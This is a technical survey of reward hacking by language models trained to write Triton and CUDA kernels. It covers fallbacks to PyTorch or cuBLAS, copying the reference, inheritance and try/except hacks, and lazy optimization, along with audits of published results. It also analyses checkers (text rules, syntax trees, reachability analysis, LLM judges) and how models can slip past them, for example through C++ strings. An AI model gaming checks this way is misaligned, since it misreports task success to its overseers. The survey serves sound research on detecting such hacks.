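In this submission, cuBLAS does nearly all of the arithmetic. The Triton kernel is not an identity kernel or a no-op, because removing its launch would make the output wrong. But the submission gains nothing from fusion, because torch.matmul has already written the product to memory when the Triton kernel starts. The speedup is therefore about 1 and the reward about 2, the same as for copying the reference.

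Li, Wang and colleagues found that, given a convolution and a ReLU, their model often wrote a valid Triton kernel for the ReLU and left the convolution in PyTorch. They call such low-quality implementations highly prevalent in all the models they evaluated, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, but give no count. Triton sometimes does more of the computation. In a sample from the training of Woo and colleagues' model, a Triton kernel computes two linear layers of a graph network, and PyTorch's batched matrix product, torch.bmm, does the multiplication between them. They count this as invalid too.

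Mixing PyTorch and Triton is easy because both use the same Python objects. A Triton kernel launch accepts PyTorch tensors directly, so the result of torch.matmul can go into a Triton kernel on the next line, and the model can switch between the two at any operator. The mixture is also easy to detect because the call to torch.matmul is in the Python source, where reachability analysis or a language model acting as a judge can look for it. When the code runs, the call passes through PyTorch's dispatcher and starts a cuBLAS kernel, so a record of launches includes a library kernel alongside the Triton one.

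This pattern also appears in models' training data. KernelBook, a public collection of about 18,000 PyTorch programs with Triton versions, contains a lot of Triton code produced by PyTorch's compiler. In an example from Woo and colleagues, the compiled code calls a library routine for the convolution and uses a Triton kernel only to add the bias. This is a sensible way to get fast code, but a model that imitates it learns to leave the convolution to a library before any reward is involved. Woo and colleagues therefore replaced KernelBook's Triton code with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Li, Wang and colleagues had built part of their training set from compiler output that a language model had rewritten to be more readable.

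### How common the shortcuts are

Woo and colleagues measured how much these shortcuts inflate benchmark results. They took ten samples per task from each model on KernelBench's Level 1 and Level 2, the latter consisting of a hundred short chains of operators. A task counted as solved if at least one sample was correct. They then recounted with a validity check, which requires the submission to call a Triton kernel and rejects code that leaves core computation to PyTorch. The check combines fixed rules with a language model judge, Qwen3-235B. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

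| Model | Level 1, outputs only | Level 1, valid code | Level 2, outputs only | Level 2, valid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton (8B) | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| KernelLLM (8B) | 34 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 (8B, no kernel training) | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (685B) | 74 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 87 | 81 | 81 | 15 |
| TritonRL (8B), taught from DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |

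On Level 1 most models lose little, because a single operator rarely has an easy part to split off. Nearly every Level 2 task has one, and scores there fall sharply, with AutoTriton dropping from 94 to 1 per cent. Woo and colleagues stress that their model loses at most 3 points on Level 1, but on Level 2 it drops from 77 to 23 per cent, even though they trained it with the validity check. A later version, which learned from GPT-OSS solutions and trained on more varied input shapes, drops only from 37 to 28 per cent.

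Not all of these shortcuts come from reinforcement learning. Qwen3 had no kernel training, KernelLLM learned only by imitating the examples in KernelBook, and the large general models never trained against this reward. The wording of the task may also matter. For KernelBench, Li, Wang and colleagues prompt the model to "Optimize the architecture with custom Triton kernels!" and don't forbid leaving some operators in PyTorch.

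Training seems to change the kind of failure. Woo and colleagues compared AutoTriton and KernelLLM with the base models they came from. Fine-tuning increased the share of valid code overall and reduced the share with no Triton kernel, but it greatly increased the share that contains a kernel and doesn't use it to do the task. For AutoTriton, the share of tasks with at least one valid sample rose from 91 to 97 per cent on Level 1 and fell from 49 to 11 per cent on Level 2. The comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the supervised examples, since AutoTriton trained on both.

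Liu and colleagues also tested the released AutoTriton model and counted about 10 per cent of its Level 1 outputs as hacks, whereas Woo and colleagues found that 35 per cent of single Level 1 attempts were invalid. The gap is wider on Level 2. Liu and colleagues found that 30.6 per cent of AutoTriton's samples were correct and at least as fast as the reference, after removing hacks. Woo and colleagues found a valid, correct solution for only one task in a hundred, even with ten attempts at each.

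The hacking rates probably differ mainly because the rules differ. Liu and colleagues reject a submission if no Triton kernel runs, so the mixed submission for the running example would pass their check, but Woo and colleagues would reject it. Liu and colleagues also object that a language model is an imprecise judge, and that imprecision may account for some of the difference. A published hacking rate means little unless readers know which rule was used to count hacks.

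Even the looser rule catches many hacks. After supervised training on GPT-5's solutions, Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model began reinforcement learning with hacks in about 20 per cent of its Level 2 outputs. With the check in place, this fell to about 3 per cent during training, and to 1.7 per cent on Level 1. When they turned the check off in an experiment with a smaller model, progress stopped after about 50 steps.

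These rates come from small specialised models and from general models released in 2025. More recent work describes the same shortcuts but gives no rates. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) trains a model to write Triton for Huawei's Ascend chips. Its checker rejects submissions that contain no kernel, never call their kernel, use a placeholder kernel that only copies, or leave some computation in PyTorch beside a real kernel. *iCoder-27B* requires all computation to happen in Triton for some tasks, but its KernelBench tasks allow the model to replace only some of the operators.

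### Lazy optimization

Liu and colleagues call the mixed submission lazy optimization rather than a hack. They mean a correct kernel that does real work on a trivial part of the task and leaves the slow part unchanged. In their example, the model wrote a kernel for a sum over channels and left everything else in PyTorch. The kernel accounted for well under 1 per cent of the GPU time.

Raising the speed threshold exposes lazy optimization. On Level 2, 30.6 per cent of AutoTriton's samples are at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2 per cent are at least 1.2 times as fast. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures are 50.0 and 26.7 per cent. A threshold of 1 is a weak test because a submission that does almost the same work as the reference will run at about the same speed, and timing noise can push it over the threshold. Not every kernel between the two thresholds is lazy, however, since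 good fusion may also gain only 10 per cent.

In one of Liu and colleagues' training runs, the share of kernels above the 1.2 threshold stopped rising after about 100 steps, while the share above 1 kept growing. They first suspected unstable training. Correcting for a mismatch between the software that generated the samples and the software that trained on them made training smoother, but it did not raise the ceiling. They then changed the reward to

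R = C + C × speedup + C × (T_generated / T_total)

where T_generated is the GPU time spent in the model's own kernels and T_total is all the GPU time of the submission. The mixed submission for the running example spends about 13 per cent of its time in the ReLU kernel, so it earns 1 + 1 + 0.13 = 2.13. A perfect fused kernel earns 1 + 1.14 + 1 = 3.14. To match the mixed submission, the model now has to get the fused kernel right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent under the original reward.

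In the running example, the speedup doesn't dominate this reward, although Liu and colleagues argue that it still does because the new term can't exceed 1. No kernel there can be much more than 1.14 times as fast as the reference, so a fused kernel at half the reference's speed, which earns 2.5, scores higher than the mixed submission. This suits a project meant to teach kernel writing, but not one meant only to produce fast code.

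They also drop lazy samples from the training data. The chance of keeping a sample is zero if the model's kernels take less than 30 per cent of the GPU time, and rises to one at 40 per cent. The mixed submission, at 13 per cent, would always be dropped. Adding both measures substantially raised the share of kernels above the 1.2 threshold. The final 8-billion-parameter model reached 20.0 per cent on Level 2, up from 5.6 per cent before reinforcement learning.

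The model's code still relied on libraries for some operations. In one of the better results, its own kernels took 86 per cent of the GPU time, but the convolution stayed in PyTorch. Liu and colleagues saw the model try to write convolutions in Triton during training. It couldn't match cuDNN and went back to fusing the operations around them.

A faster baseline also makes lazy optimization less rewarding. When Liu and colleagues compared submissions with the output of torch.compile, which already fuses simple operations, the share of GPT-5's Level 2 kernels that matched or beat the baseline fell from 46.7 to 22.1 per cent.

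## Shortcuts in inline CUDA submissions

An inline CUDA submission has two layers of host code, the Python class and the C++ function that launches the kernel. From either layer, a model can call PyTorch or a vendor library to do the work the kernel should do. The fallbacks whose code researchers have published are in the Python class and resemble the Triton shortcuts.

### Fallbacks in the Python class

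*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write inline CUDA over several turns, with feedback from the harness after each one. In early experiments, smaller models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often hacked the reward. The paper includes shortened examples of three hacks, all for a ReLU task.

The simplest shortcut copies the reference. The forward method creates PyTorch's own ReLU layer and returns its output, so the file needs no CUDA.

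Another hack uses inheritance. The file defines a class with a CUDA implementation, then a second class with the same name that inherits from the reference and adds nothing. Python keeps only the later definition, so the harness runs the reference's forward method, and nothing calls the CUDA code that remains in the file.

In the remaining example, the model wraps a broken kernel in a Python try/except block that falls back to PyTorch when the kernel fails. For the running example, the code would look like this.

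```python
class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, A, B):
        try:
            return ext.matmul_relu(A, B)              # the CUDA extension
        except Exception:
            return torch.relu(torch.matmul(A, B))     # the reference
```

The fallback mainly helps kernels that fail to compile, provided that the submission also catches the error from load_inline. It doesn't help a kernel that runs and returns wrong numbers, because wrong numbers raise no exception. Such a fallback is good practice in ordinary software, where users would rather have a slow result than none, but in training it makes a failed kernel count as a correct submission. The harness then tells the model that its submission is correct but could be faster, instead of passing it the compiler's error message for its next turn.

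### Why training reinforces the fallback

Baronio and colleagues explain these hacks by the mechanism described earlier: when a task is too hard for the model, the hacked submissions are probably the only ones with a positive reward, so training reinforces them disproportionately. Their score for a correct submission is

S = 0.3 + T_reference / T_submission

and a wrong submission scores 0, so a copy of the reference scores 1.3. In single-turn training, the learning rule normalises the scores of 16 attempts at a task by their average and standard deviation. If 15 attempts fail and one copies the reference, the copy ends up at √15, or about 3.9, and each failure at about −0.26.

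The reward of 1.3 cancels out of this calculation. A copy with a reward of only 0.1 would also end up at 3.9, so in such a group a smaller reward for fallbacks changes nothing. Setting the reward to zero stops the reinforcement, but then all 16 attempts have the same score and the model learns nothing from the task. A check on fallbacks therefore works only if the model sometimes solves the task without a shortcut. Baronio and colleagues needed both a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, and text rules that give certain submissions a score of zero.

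Training over several turns can increase the reward for falling back to the reference early. In the final training run, the reward for each turn is its own score plus the scores of later turns, multiplied by 0.4 for every turn of delay. If the model copies the reference in all four turns, the reward for the first turn is 1.3 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064), or about 2.1. If it fails three times and then writes a genuine kernel 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch, the reward for the first turn is only 0.09. The genuine kernel gets a higher reward than copying only in the last turn, 1.4 compared with 1.3.

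The incentive to fall back is probably stronger in CUDA than in Triton, because correct CUDA is harder to write. Ke and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write example solutions in both languages for the same 71,996 kernel tasks and kept only the correct ones, which left 42,454 in CUDA and 59,998 in Triton. If the model made one attempt per task, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time in CUDA and 83 per cent in Triton. Some of this gap could come from fallbacks that passed the correctness test, so it is only a rough measure of difficulty.

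### Stronger models and the easy operators

Baronio and colleagues still saw this problem with stronger starting models. On KernelBench's Level 2, these models fused only simple operators, such as ReLU or a maximum, and left the convolution in PyTorch. Such code is the CUDA version of the mixed Triton submission, and it passes a check that the extension compiles, runs and affects the output.

In *StitchCUDA*, Li and colleagues later saw the same behaviour in the finished model, Kevin-32B. In many tasks with several operators, it wrote a ReLU kernel and left the convolutions and matrix products unchanged. Sometimes it replaced only one of several ReLUs. These programs' running times typically changed by less than 5 per cent.

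Li and colleagues read the reasoning that models produced before writing such code. A common argument was that PyTorch's convolution already uses a vendor library, which is hard to beat, so the simpler operators should come first. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of confidence. It could equally be a fair estimate of the chance of beating the library, and a reward for speed gives the model no reason to try.

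The estimate is not always right, however. Baronio and colleagues give an example in which a three-dimensional convolution is followed by three functions that need little computation. Kevin-32B wrote the whole computation as one CUDA kernel, and its first version ran 1.06 times as fast as PyTorch. After a compilation error and a slower attempt, the model made the size of the convolution window a compile-time constant on the seventh turn. This let the compiler unroll the inner loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93.

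Li and colleagues also counted the more blatant hacks, in which the code used only PyTorch or returned hard-coded outputs. They ran different models in the same multi-agent system, gave each up to 15 rounds on 50 held-out KernelBench tasks, and had CUDA experts look for these hacks. The prompt told the models to write at least one kernel of their own and not to copy PyTorch's functions.

| Model writing the code | Tasks with a hack in some round | Tasks with hacks in all rounds |
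|---|---|---|
| Kevin-32B | 22 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no kernel training | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, rewarded for correctness and speed | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with the added rubric reward | 8 | 0 |

The figure of 16 comes from Li and colleagues' table and matches its breakdown by level, although their text gives 10. Kevin-32B started from a different model, so its 22 doesn't show how much its training contributed. The three Qwen3 rows, which allow a better comparison, suggest that a reward based only on correctness and speed made hacking more common, and that the rubric reward, in which a language model also grades each submission, brought it back to roughly its starting level. With 50 tasks, the difference between 8 and 10 means little. Neither category includes submissions that rewrite only an easy operator.

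### The audit of CUDA-L1

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning and published one final program for each of KernelBench's 250 tasks. It reports an average speedup of 3.12× on an A100 GPU, with a median of 1.42× and a maximum of 120×. *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival system, examined the published programs and found that nine of the ten with the largest reported speedups contained no custom CUDA kernel and relied on PyTorch's own operators.

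The second-fastest of these programs, from CUDA-L1, has a reported speedup of 64.4 and solves the diagonal-matrix task mentioned earlier. It uses the same simplification as the agent of Dai and colleagues, but with ordinary PyTorch multiplication instead of a CUDA kernel. With 4096 by 4096 matrices, this reduces the work from about 137 billion operations to 17 million, and the speedup is real. The CUDA-L1 paper presents it as a success, which is fair if the goal is fast code, but it is not evidence that the model can write CUDA.

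The program ranked first, with a reported speedup of 120.3, is harder to explain. The task applies a 3D convolution, group normalisation, a minimum, a clamp and dropout. Zhang and colleagues print a program that does all five steps in PyTorch, which could hardly run 120 times as fast as a reference that does the same. The speedup may come from the task's default settings, which first cap every value at 0 and then clamp it to between 0 and 1, so every output is zero whatever the input. A program could skip the convolution and return zeros, which would be correct and extremely fast but of no use for learning to write kernels. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this.

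They also noticed that many reported speedups were within about 5 per cent of 1, and attribute these to programs that fall back to PyTorch when their own kernel fails to compile. Their example is a batched matrix product with a reported speedup of 1.006. Its forward method calls torch.bmm, the PyTorch operator that the task asks the model to replace, if the CUDA module failed to load or the custom kernel raises an exception. The speedup is consistent with a fallback, but only running the program would show which branch it took.

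The audit does not show that most of CUDA-L1's programs lack kernels. The ten largest speedups are an unusual sample, because gains of that size tend to come from avoiding work, which PyTorch alone can often do. Programs with speedups near 1 are also a minority. CUDA-L1 reports that three quarters of the speedups are at least 1.17, so at most about 62 of the 250 tasks can be near 1. The paper counts a program as faster only if its speedup is above 1.01, so the batched product counts as correct but not as faster.

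In the current version of their paper, accepted at ICLR 2026, the CUDA-L1 team do not cite Zhang and colleagues or answer the criticism. They list several reward hacks from their own training, including a timing exploit, but not leaving the work to PyTorch. They prompt the model for an "improved CUDA kernel" but explicitly forbid only caching results and changing the task's parameters. The two groups therefore seem to disagree partly about what the task is. Zhang and colleagues call a program without a kernel a "fake kernel", while the CUDA-L1 team mostly treat a result as genuine if the speedup is real.

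Zhang and colleagues say they checked all the kernels in their own experiments by hand to avoid such cases. But their first prompt lets the model replace some operators and leave others unchanged, so a program with a single ReLU kernel would follow the instructions. Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CudaForge, later reported that CudaForge also tends to rewrite only the easy parts.

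### The same shortcut in C++

The model can also move the mixed submission entirely into the C++ function. In the following outline for the running example, ATen computes the product and the model's own kernel applies the ReLU. This code replaces the contents of the `cuda_src` string in the honest submission.

```cpp
// device code
__global__ void relu_kernel(__nv_bfloat16* C, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
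    if (i < n)
        C[i] = __float2bfloat16(fmaxf(__bfloat162float(C[i]), 0.0f));
}

// host code, in C++
torch::Tensor matmul_relu(torch::Tensor A, torch::Tensor B) {
    auto C = at::matmul(A, B);            // the costly step, in ATen
    int n = C.numel();
    relu_kernel<<<(n + 255) / 256, 256>>>(
        (__nv_bfloat16*)C.data_ptr(), n);
    return C;
}
```

The rest of the file is the same as in the honest submission: it declares `matmul_relu`, calls load_inline, and defines a forward method that returns `ext.matmul_relu(A, B)`. The file also contains a real `__global__` function, which runs and affects the result. The submission's speedup is about 1, like that of the mixed Triton submission, so Baronio and colleagues' formula would give it about the same score as a copy of the reference.

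With cuBLAS, only the host function changes.

```cpp
torch::Tensor matmul_relu(torch::Tensor A, torch::Tensor B) {
    auto C = torch::empty_like(A);
    // set up cuBLAS and describe the matrices
    cublasGemmEx(/* A, B, C, sizes, data types */);
    // launch relu_kernel on C, as before
    return C;
}
```

This version takes more work because the model has to include the cuBLAS header, get a handle (the object that holds the library's settings) and allow for a different memory layout. cuBLAS expects matrices stored column by column, while PyTorch normally stores them row by row.

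A person who reads the whole file can find either call, because the C++ source is there as text. But a tool that parses the file as Python gets the entire C++ program as a single string, and the only operation it finds in forward is a call to a function from a compiled module.

| Who computes the product | Operation in the forward method | Where the source names the library routine |
|---|---|---|
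| torch.matmul, called from Python | torch.matmul | Python code |
| at::matmul, called from C++ | ext.matmul_relu | C++ string |
| cuBLAS, called from C++ | ext.matmul_relu | C++ string |
| The model's own kernel | ext.matmul_relu | Nowhere |

The last three forward methods are identical, so a rule that checks only forward cannot distinguish the genuine kernel from the two fallbacks. The cuBLAS version may leave one trace in the Python code, because the submission may have to name the library in load_inline's linker options. If a project allows cuBLAS, the same option will also appear in legitimate submissions.

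The other shortcuts from Triton can also occur here. The C++ function could compute everything with ATen and never launch its kernel, or launch a kernel that only copies ATen's result. From Python, each would again be a single call to the extension.

### How much evidence there is for C++ fallbacks

All of this follows from how PyTorch builds extensions, but it doesn't show that models take these shortcuts in training. Baronio et al. and Zhang et al. print only Python fallbacks, and neither group reports a submission that passed the main computation to ATen or cuBLAS from C++ to avoid writing a kernel.

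The closest report is the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's list of common reward hacks, which starts with models that call "high-level operators like torch or cuBLAS". PyTorch has no direct Python interface to cuBLAS routines, so a literal cuBLAS call would most likely come from C++. But the lab may mean PyTorch operators that run cuBLAS underneath. The lab gives no example or count and does not say which layer the calls were in.

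There is better evidence that models can write such calls, such as the permitted cuDNN calls in Dai and colleagues' ResNet program. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a language model that reviews kernels suggests using cuBLASLt or CUTLASS in a new PyTorch extension to fuse a matrix product with the steps after it. They criticise the suggestion as a poor match for the bottleneck and hard to carry out, not as a way around the task, and they show no resulting code.

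Ordinary ATen calls in generated C++ are well documented. The example in Baronio and colleagues' prompt allocates its output with torch::zeros_like, and Kevin-32B's convolution program uses torch::empty. These calls are harmless, but they show that the model regularly writes C++ that can call PyTorch's operators.

The lack of printed cases is weak evidence that C++ fallbacks are rare. As long as a harness accepts torch.matmul in forward, the model gains nothing by moving the call into C++. Once a check gives zero reward to calls in Python but not to their C++ equivalents, the C++ version becomes the easiest way to get the same reward. The published counts might not show this change, because Li and colleagues group hacks into PyTorch-only code and hard-coded outputs without recording whether the call came from Python or C++.

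A useful audit would record, for each correct submission, which layer started each computationally heavy operation and whether the model's own kernel performed any of them. Comparing the two languages would also require models trained in the same way for each. Ke and colleagues have such a pair, and its single attempts at Level 1 were correct 75.8 per cent of the time in CUDA and 77.2 per cent in Triton. Because these rates are similar, a difference in fallbacks would be easier to attribute to the language.

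## Checking the source code before it runs

A static check reads a submission's source without running it. It needs no GPU, and the simpler kinds take a fraction of a second, so a harness can apply them before compiling anything. Baronio and colleagues' harness first confirms that the submission uses inline CUDA and looks for known reward hacks, then compiles the code and tests its outputs.

### Text rules

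The simplest static check searches the file for forbidden words. Baronio and colleagues give zero reward to any submission that contains torch.nn, torch.nn.functional, try, except or pass. They ban the two PyTorch names to catch copies of the reference, try and except to catch the fallback for a broken kernel, and pass to catch the inheritance hack.

Taken literally, the first rule would reject almost everything, because ModelNew normally inherits from torch.nn.Module. The fused 3D convolution that they present as a success also uses torch.nn.Parameter and torch.nn.init to set up its weights. Their prompt permits parameters, containers and initialisation functions, so the rule they ran presumably does too.

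The rule also misses a direct copy of the reference's forward method in the running example. That method calls torch.matmul and torch.relu, which belong to neither forbidden namespace, so the copy contains none of the five words. In their main text, Baronio and colleagues describe a ban on "any PyTorch functional operators", which might cover these calls, but the rules they list do not.

A plain text search that enforces the ban on `pass` would also reject genuine kernels, such as one that keeps the docstring "Forward pass of the model" from the 3D convolution reference, or one with a CUDA comment like "first pass: find the maximum". It would be safer to test for inheritance directly, by checking whether `ModelNew` has the reference class as a parent.

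It is hard to tell how well these rules worked. Li and colleagues later counted many blatant hacks in the output of the finished model, Kevin-32B, but they ran it in their own system with a different prompt. The model may have learned to write hacks in a form that the rules missed, or it may have returned to earlier hacks once they were no longer penalised.

KernelBench gained a larger set of text rules in January 2026. *Static Kernel Code Checker*, by the project's developer simonguozirui (2025), separates strictly prohibited patterns from those that are only possible hacks. The checker takes the source and the name of the kernel language, and returns a verdict with lists of errors and warnings. The language matters because a Triton kernel is marked with `@triton.jit` and a CUDA kernel with `__global__`.

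By default, calls to PyTorch's operators produce only a warning, because a KernelBench submission may leave some operators unchanged. A project that bans these calls entirely can turn the warnings into errors. simonguozirui warns that the list of patterns is incomplete and does not replace checks at run time.

One advantage of text rules for inline CUDA is that they search the whole file, including the C++ held in strings. A rule for "cublas" would find a cuBLAS call there. But a rule for torch.matmul does not match at::matmul, so a list of rules written for Python misses the same operation in C++.

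### Syntax trees

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, which records each definition, assignment and call as a separate node. With the tree, a checker can distinguish a call to torch.matmul from the same text in a comment and identify the function that contains the call.

*CodeChecker* works this way. It belongs to AKG, the kernel-generation project of Huawei's MindSpore framework, and runs before any code reaches a device. Its first four stages check that the file parses, that it compiles to Python bytecode, that its imports exist, and that no stray text in another script has slipped in among the code. If the language is Triton, a compliance stage follows, which rejects a submission in four cases:

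- It defines no function with a Triton decorator.
- It defines a kernel but never launches it with a grid in square brackets.
- Its forward method calls a PyTorch operation on the "hard" list.
- Its forward method calls an operation on the "soft" list and the submission launches no kernel.

The soft list includes layer and batch normalisation, pooling, interpolation and cumulative sums. The developers put them there because some existing programs for Huawei's Ascend chips use these operations to prepare a kernel's input.

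Under these definitions, the soft list never changes whether a submission passes. A submission that launches no kernel fails one of the first two tests, so the fourth only makes the error message more specific. A submission that launches any kernel may use everything on the soft list. For example, if the task is pooling followed by a ReLU, it can do the pooling in PyTorch and only the ReLU in a Triton kernel.

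The hard list is much stricter. When it includes matmul, the checker rejects the running example's mixed submission, even though the submission's ReLU kernel is real and necessary.

The check covers only calls in the body of `forward` that begin with a listed name such as `torch`. It misses calls in helper functions outside `forward`. It also misses the matrix product `A @ B`, because Python's parser records `@` as an operator, not a call. Woo and colleagues count the `@` operator as a way of handing work to PyTorch, and a checker that bans `torch.matmul` should also ban `@`.

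When a submission fails, *CodeChecker* reports the line, the reason and a suggested correction, all of which go into the prompt for the next attempt. Tehrani and colleagues likewise have a tool that explains to the model why its code counts as a hack. This helps with honest mistakes, but in training, a model that learns which call was forbidden can respond either by implementing the operation itself or by writing the call in a form that the checker doesn't detect.

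The compliance stage doesn't run for CUDA by default. The search for stray text skips comments and strings, so it skips the whole C++ program in an inline CUDA submission, because that program is written as a string.

### Following names to a kernel

Tehrani and colleagues use a more general method, static reachability analysis. It tests whether the class that the harness runs reaches a kernel, directly or through other functions in the file. The steps are as follows.

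```python
def has_reachable_kernel(file, entry="ModelNew"):
    kernels = triton_jit_functions(file) | load_inline_functions(file)
    reached, to_visit = {entry}, [entry]
    while to_visit:
        definition = top_level_definition(file, to_visit.pop())
        if definition is None:        # not a function or class in this file
            continue
        for name in names_used_in(definition):
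            if name not in reached:
                reached.add(name)
                to_visit.append(name)
    return bool(kernels & reached)
```

The first line of the body collects the kernels, which are the functions that have the `@triton.jit` decorator or that the file registers through `load_inline`. The loop then starts at `ModelNew` and collects every name in its code. Whenever a name belongs to a top-level function or class, the loop searches that definition too. The loop stops when it finds no new names, which must happen because the file has a finite number of names and each enters the list once. If none of the collected names is a kernel, the reward is zero.

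The honest Triton submission passes because the search finds `matmul_relu_kernel` in its forward method. A copy of the reference fails because the search finds only PyTorch functions. A submission that defines a kernel but never uses it also fails, since the search never reaches the kernel from ModelNew.

The algorithm checks only that the kernel's name occurs somewhere in code that the entry class refers to, although Tehrani and colleagues describe the method as enforcing that the code launches a kernel. In their "ghost optimization", a condition always selects PyTorch's attention, but the submission passes because the other branch still names the Triton version. Identity kernels, no-op kernels, kernels with unused outputs and the mixed submission for the running example also pass.

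The method as described can also reject legitimate code. Suppose a file contains the top-level line `fused = ext.matmul_relu`, and `forward` calls `fused(A, B)`. The search finds `fused` but stops there because it is defined by an assignment, not as a function or class. A checker should also follow top-level assignments.

### What a Python parser finds in a CUDA submission

For CUDA, this algorithm's set of kernels contains C++ host functions instead of kernels, because a file can register only host functions through `load_inline`. In the running example, reachability analysis can show that `forward` uses the host function `matmul_relu`, but not what that function does.

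The reason is visible in the syntax tree. Python's parser reduces the entire CUDA program to a node of this form.

```
Assign
  target: Name "cuda_src"
  value:  Constant "\n#include <cuda_bf16.h>\n\n// device code\n__global__ ..."
```

The value is a string of roughly 900 characters, which the parser treats like any other string. The syntax tree has no nodes for the kernel, the launch or the call to torch::empty_like. If the model replaces the kernel's loop with at::matmul, the text inside the string changes but the tree's structure stays the same.

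The C++ function therefore passes the reachability check whether it calls the model's own kernel, ATen or cuBLAS. PyTorch's load_inline example, which defines no kernel, would also pass. In Triton, a reachable kernel is at least device code that the model wrote.

The same limit affects harmless uses of the parser. Tehrani and colleagues cache earlier results to save evaluation time. Before each lookup, they parse the submission, drop comments and docstrings, and reprint the code in a standard format. Over three weeks, this raised the share of submissions with a stored result to about 16 per cent and saved 227.6 hours of evaluation. For inline CUDA, the procedure would leave C++ comments in place, so two submissions that differ only in a C++ comment would count as different programs.

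### Scanning the C++

To check the C++ layer, a harness needs rules for C++ spellings. The following table compares the usual ones for the running example.

| Operation | In Python | In C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product in PyTorch | torch.matmul(A, B), A @ B, A.matmul(B) | at::matmul(A, B), torch::matmul(A, B), A.matmul(B) |
| ReLU in PyTorch | torch.relu(C), C.relu() | at::relu(C), torch::relu(C), C.relu() |
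| Matrix product in cuBLAS | No direct call in PyTorch | cublasGemmEx and related functions |
| Allocating the output | torch.empty_like(A) | torch::empty_like(A), at::empty_like(A) |

Only the tensor methods have the same spelling in both languages. A ban on everything that starts with torch:: would reject honest submissions. The one in the last row needs torch::Tensor and torch::empty_like, and others allocate their outputs with torch::zeros_like or torch::empty.

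A list of permitted names is therefore more practical than a list of forbidden ones. The simplest version of the check could look like this.

```python
ALLOWED = {"Tensor", "empty", "empty_like", "zeros", "zeros_like"}
used = set(re.findall(r"\b(?:torch|at)::(\w+)", cpp_text))
forbidden = used - ALLOWED
```

The honest submission uses the names Tensor and empty_like, and nothing remains after the subtraction. If at::matmul computes the product, matmul remains and the check rejects the file. The cuBLAS version passes because cublasGemmEx has neither prefix, so vendor libraries need a separate pattern, as do Tensor methods. Honest host code calls only a few Tensor methods, such as size, numel, options and data_ptr, so a short list of permitted methods is enough.

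A usable version should also remove C++ comments first, or a comment such as "replaces at::matmul" will cause a legitimate kernel to fail the check. It should capture the full name, so that it can permit at::cuda::getCurrentCUDAStream, which returns PyTorch's current stream, without permitting everything else in at::cuda. It must also find the C++ wherever the model puts it. In Kevin-32B's convolution program, for example, the CUDA string and the call to load_inline are both inside the constructor of ModelNew.

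Regular expressions only approximate the C++ language. PyTorch's developers accept this limitation in *check kernel launches*, a tool that verifies that an error check follows every kernel launch in PyTorch's source. According to a comment in the code, the tool cannot detect all launches without a C++ syntax tree, so it searches for triple angle brackets followed by arguments in parentheses. Even this one pattern has many variations, and the test file, *test_kernel_launch_checks.py*, covers template arguments before the brackets, different spacing, and launches inside macros (names that the compiler replaces with code before it parses the program).

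PyTorch's developers have little reason to evade their own tool, but a model in training gets a reward for any form that the pattern misses. A real C++ parser is more reliable because it works after macro expansion and can resolve each call to the function it refers to. Clang, a widely used C++ compiler that also accepts CUDA, can produce a syntax tree for this check, but it must process PyTorch's large headers for each submission, with the same settings as the actual build.

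With a C++ tree, a checker could continue the reachability search from `matmul_relu` to the kernels it launches. The search would catch a host function that launches no kernels, but it would still accept the C++ version of the mixed submission, so the checker would still need the list of permitted names.

### Separate files

Part of the difficulty comes from keeping C++ in Python strings. Dai and colleagues' agent writes separate .cu, .cpp and _binding.cpp files instead, so a checker can pass each file directly to a C++ tool and apply different rules to each file type.

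The kernel files need no PyTorch headers, so a checker can reject any .cu file that includes one. Without those headers, a call to at::matmul does not compile. The same call does compile in an inline extension, because load_inline adds the headers automatically.

The submission still uses ATen under this layout, because the binding files allocate outputs with torch::empty_like, an ATen operator. The agent writes these files too, so the checker must also compare them against the list of permitted names.

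### Language-model judges

A language model can read the Python and the C++ together, without a separate parser for each. It can also recognise hacks that have no fixed text pattern, such as a kernel that adds zero to its input.

The prompt for the judge that Woo and colleagues use asks whether a Triton submission is "cheating" and gives five requirements:

1. All core computation must be in Triton.
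2. The kernel must do more than copy its input or leave it unchanged.
3. It must include every necessary step, such as the mean and variance in layer normalisation.
4. It must address a known performance bottleneck.
5. It must make efficient use of the GPU's parallelism.

The last two requirements concern a kernel's quality. A correct kernel for a single-ReLU task could fail the fourth, and a complete but slow kernel could fail the fifth. Some of the submissions that Woo and colleagues count as invalid may therefore be poor kernels rather than hacks.

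The first and third requirements also need interpretation, as two of their own model's successful solutions show. In its solution for the mean squared error, which runs 3 times as fast as PyTorch, a Triton kernel adds up the squared differences and ordinary PyTorch code divides the sum by the number of elements. To accept this solution, the judge has to decide that the division isn't core computation. Another solution, 11 times as fast as PyTorch, scales each row to multiply by a diagonal matrix. A judge might wrongly flag the lack of a full matrix product as a missing step.

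Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as the judge and call it only after a submission passes the reachability check, which avoids a model call for files with no reachable kernel. The prompt lists the known types of hack, and an extra label, unknown_category, lets the judge report a new type. GPT-5 is also the model they are training, so the judge and the trained model may share blind spots, though they do not demonstrate this.

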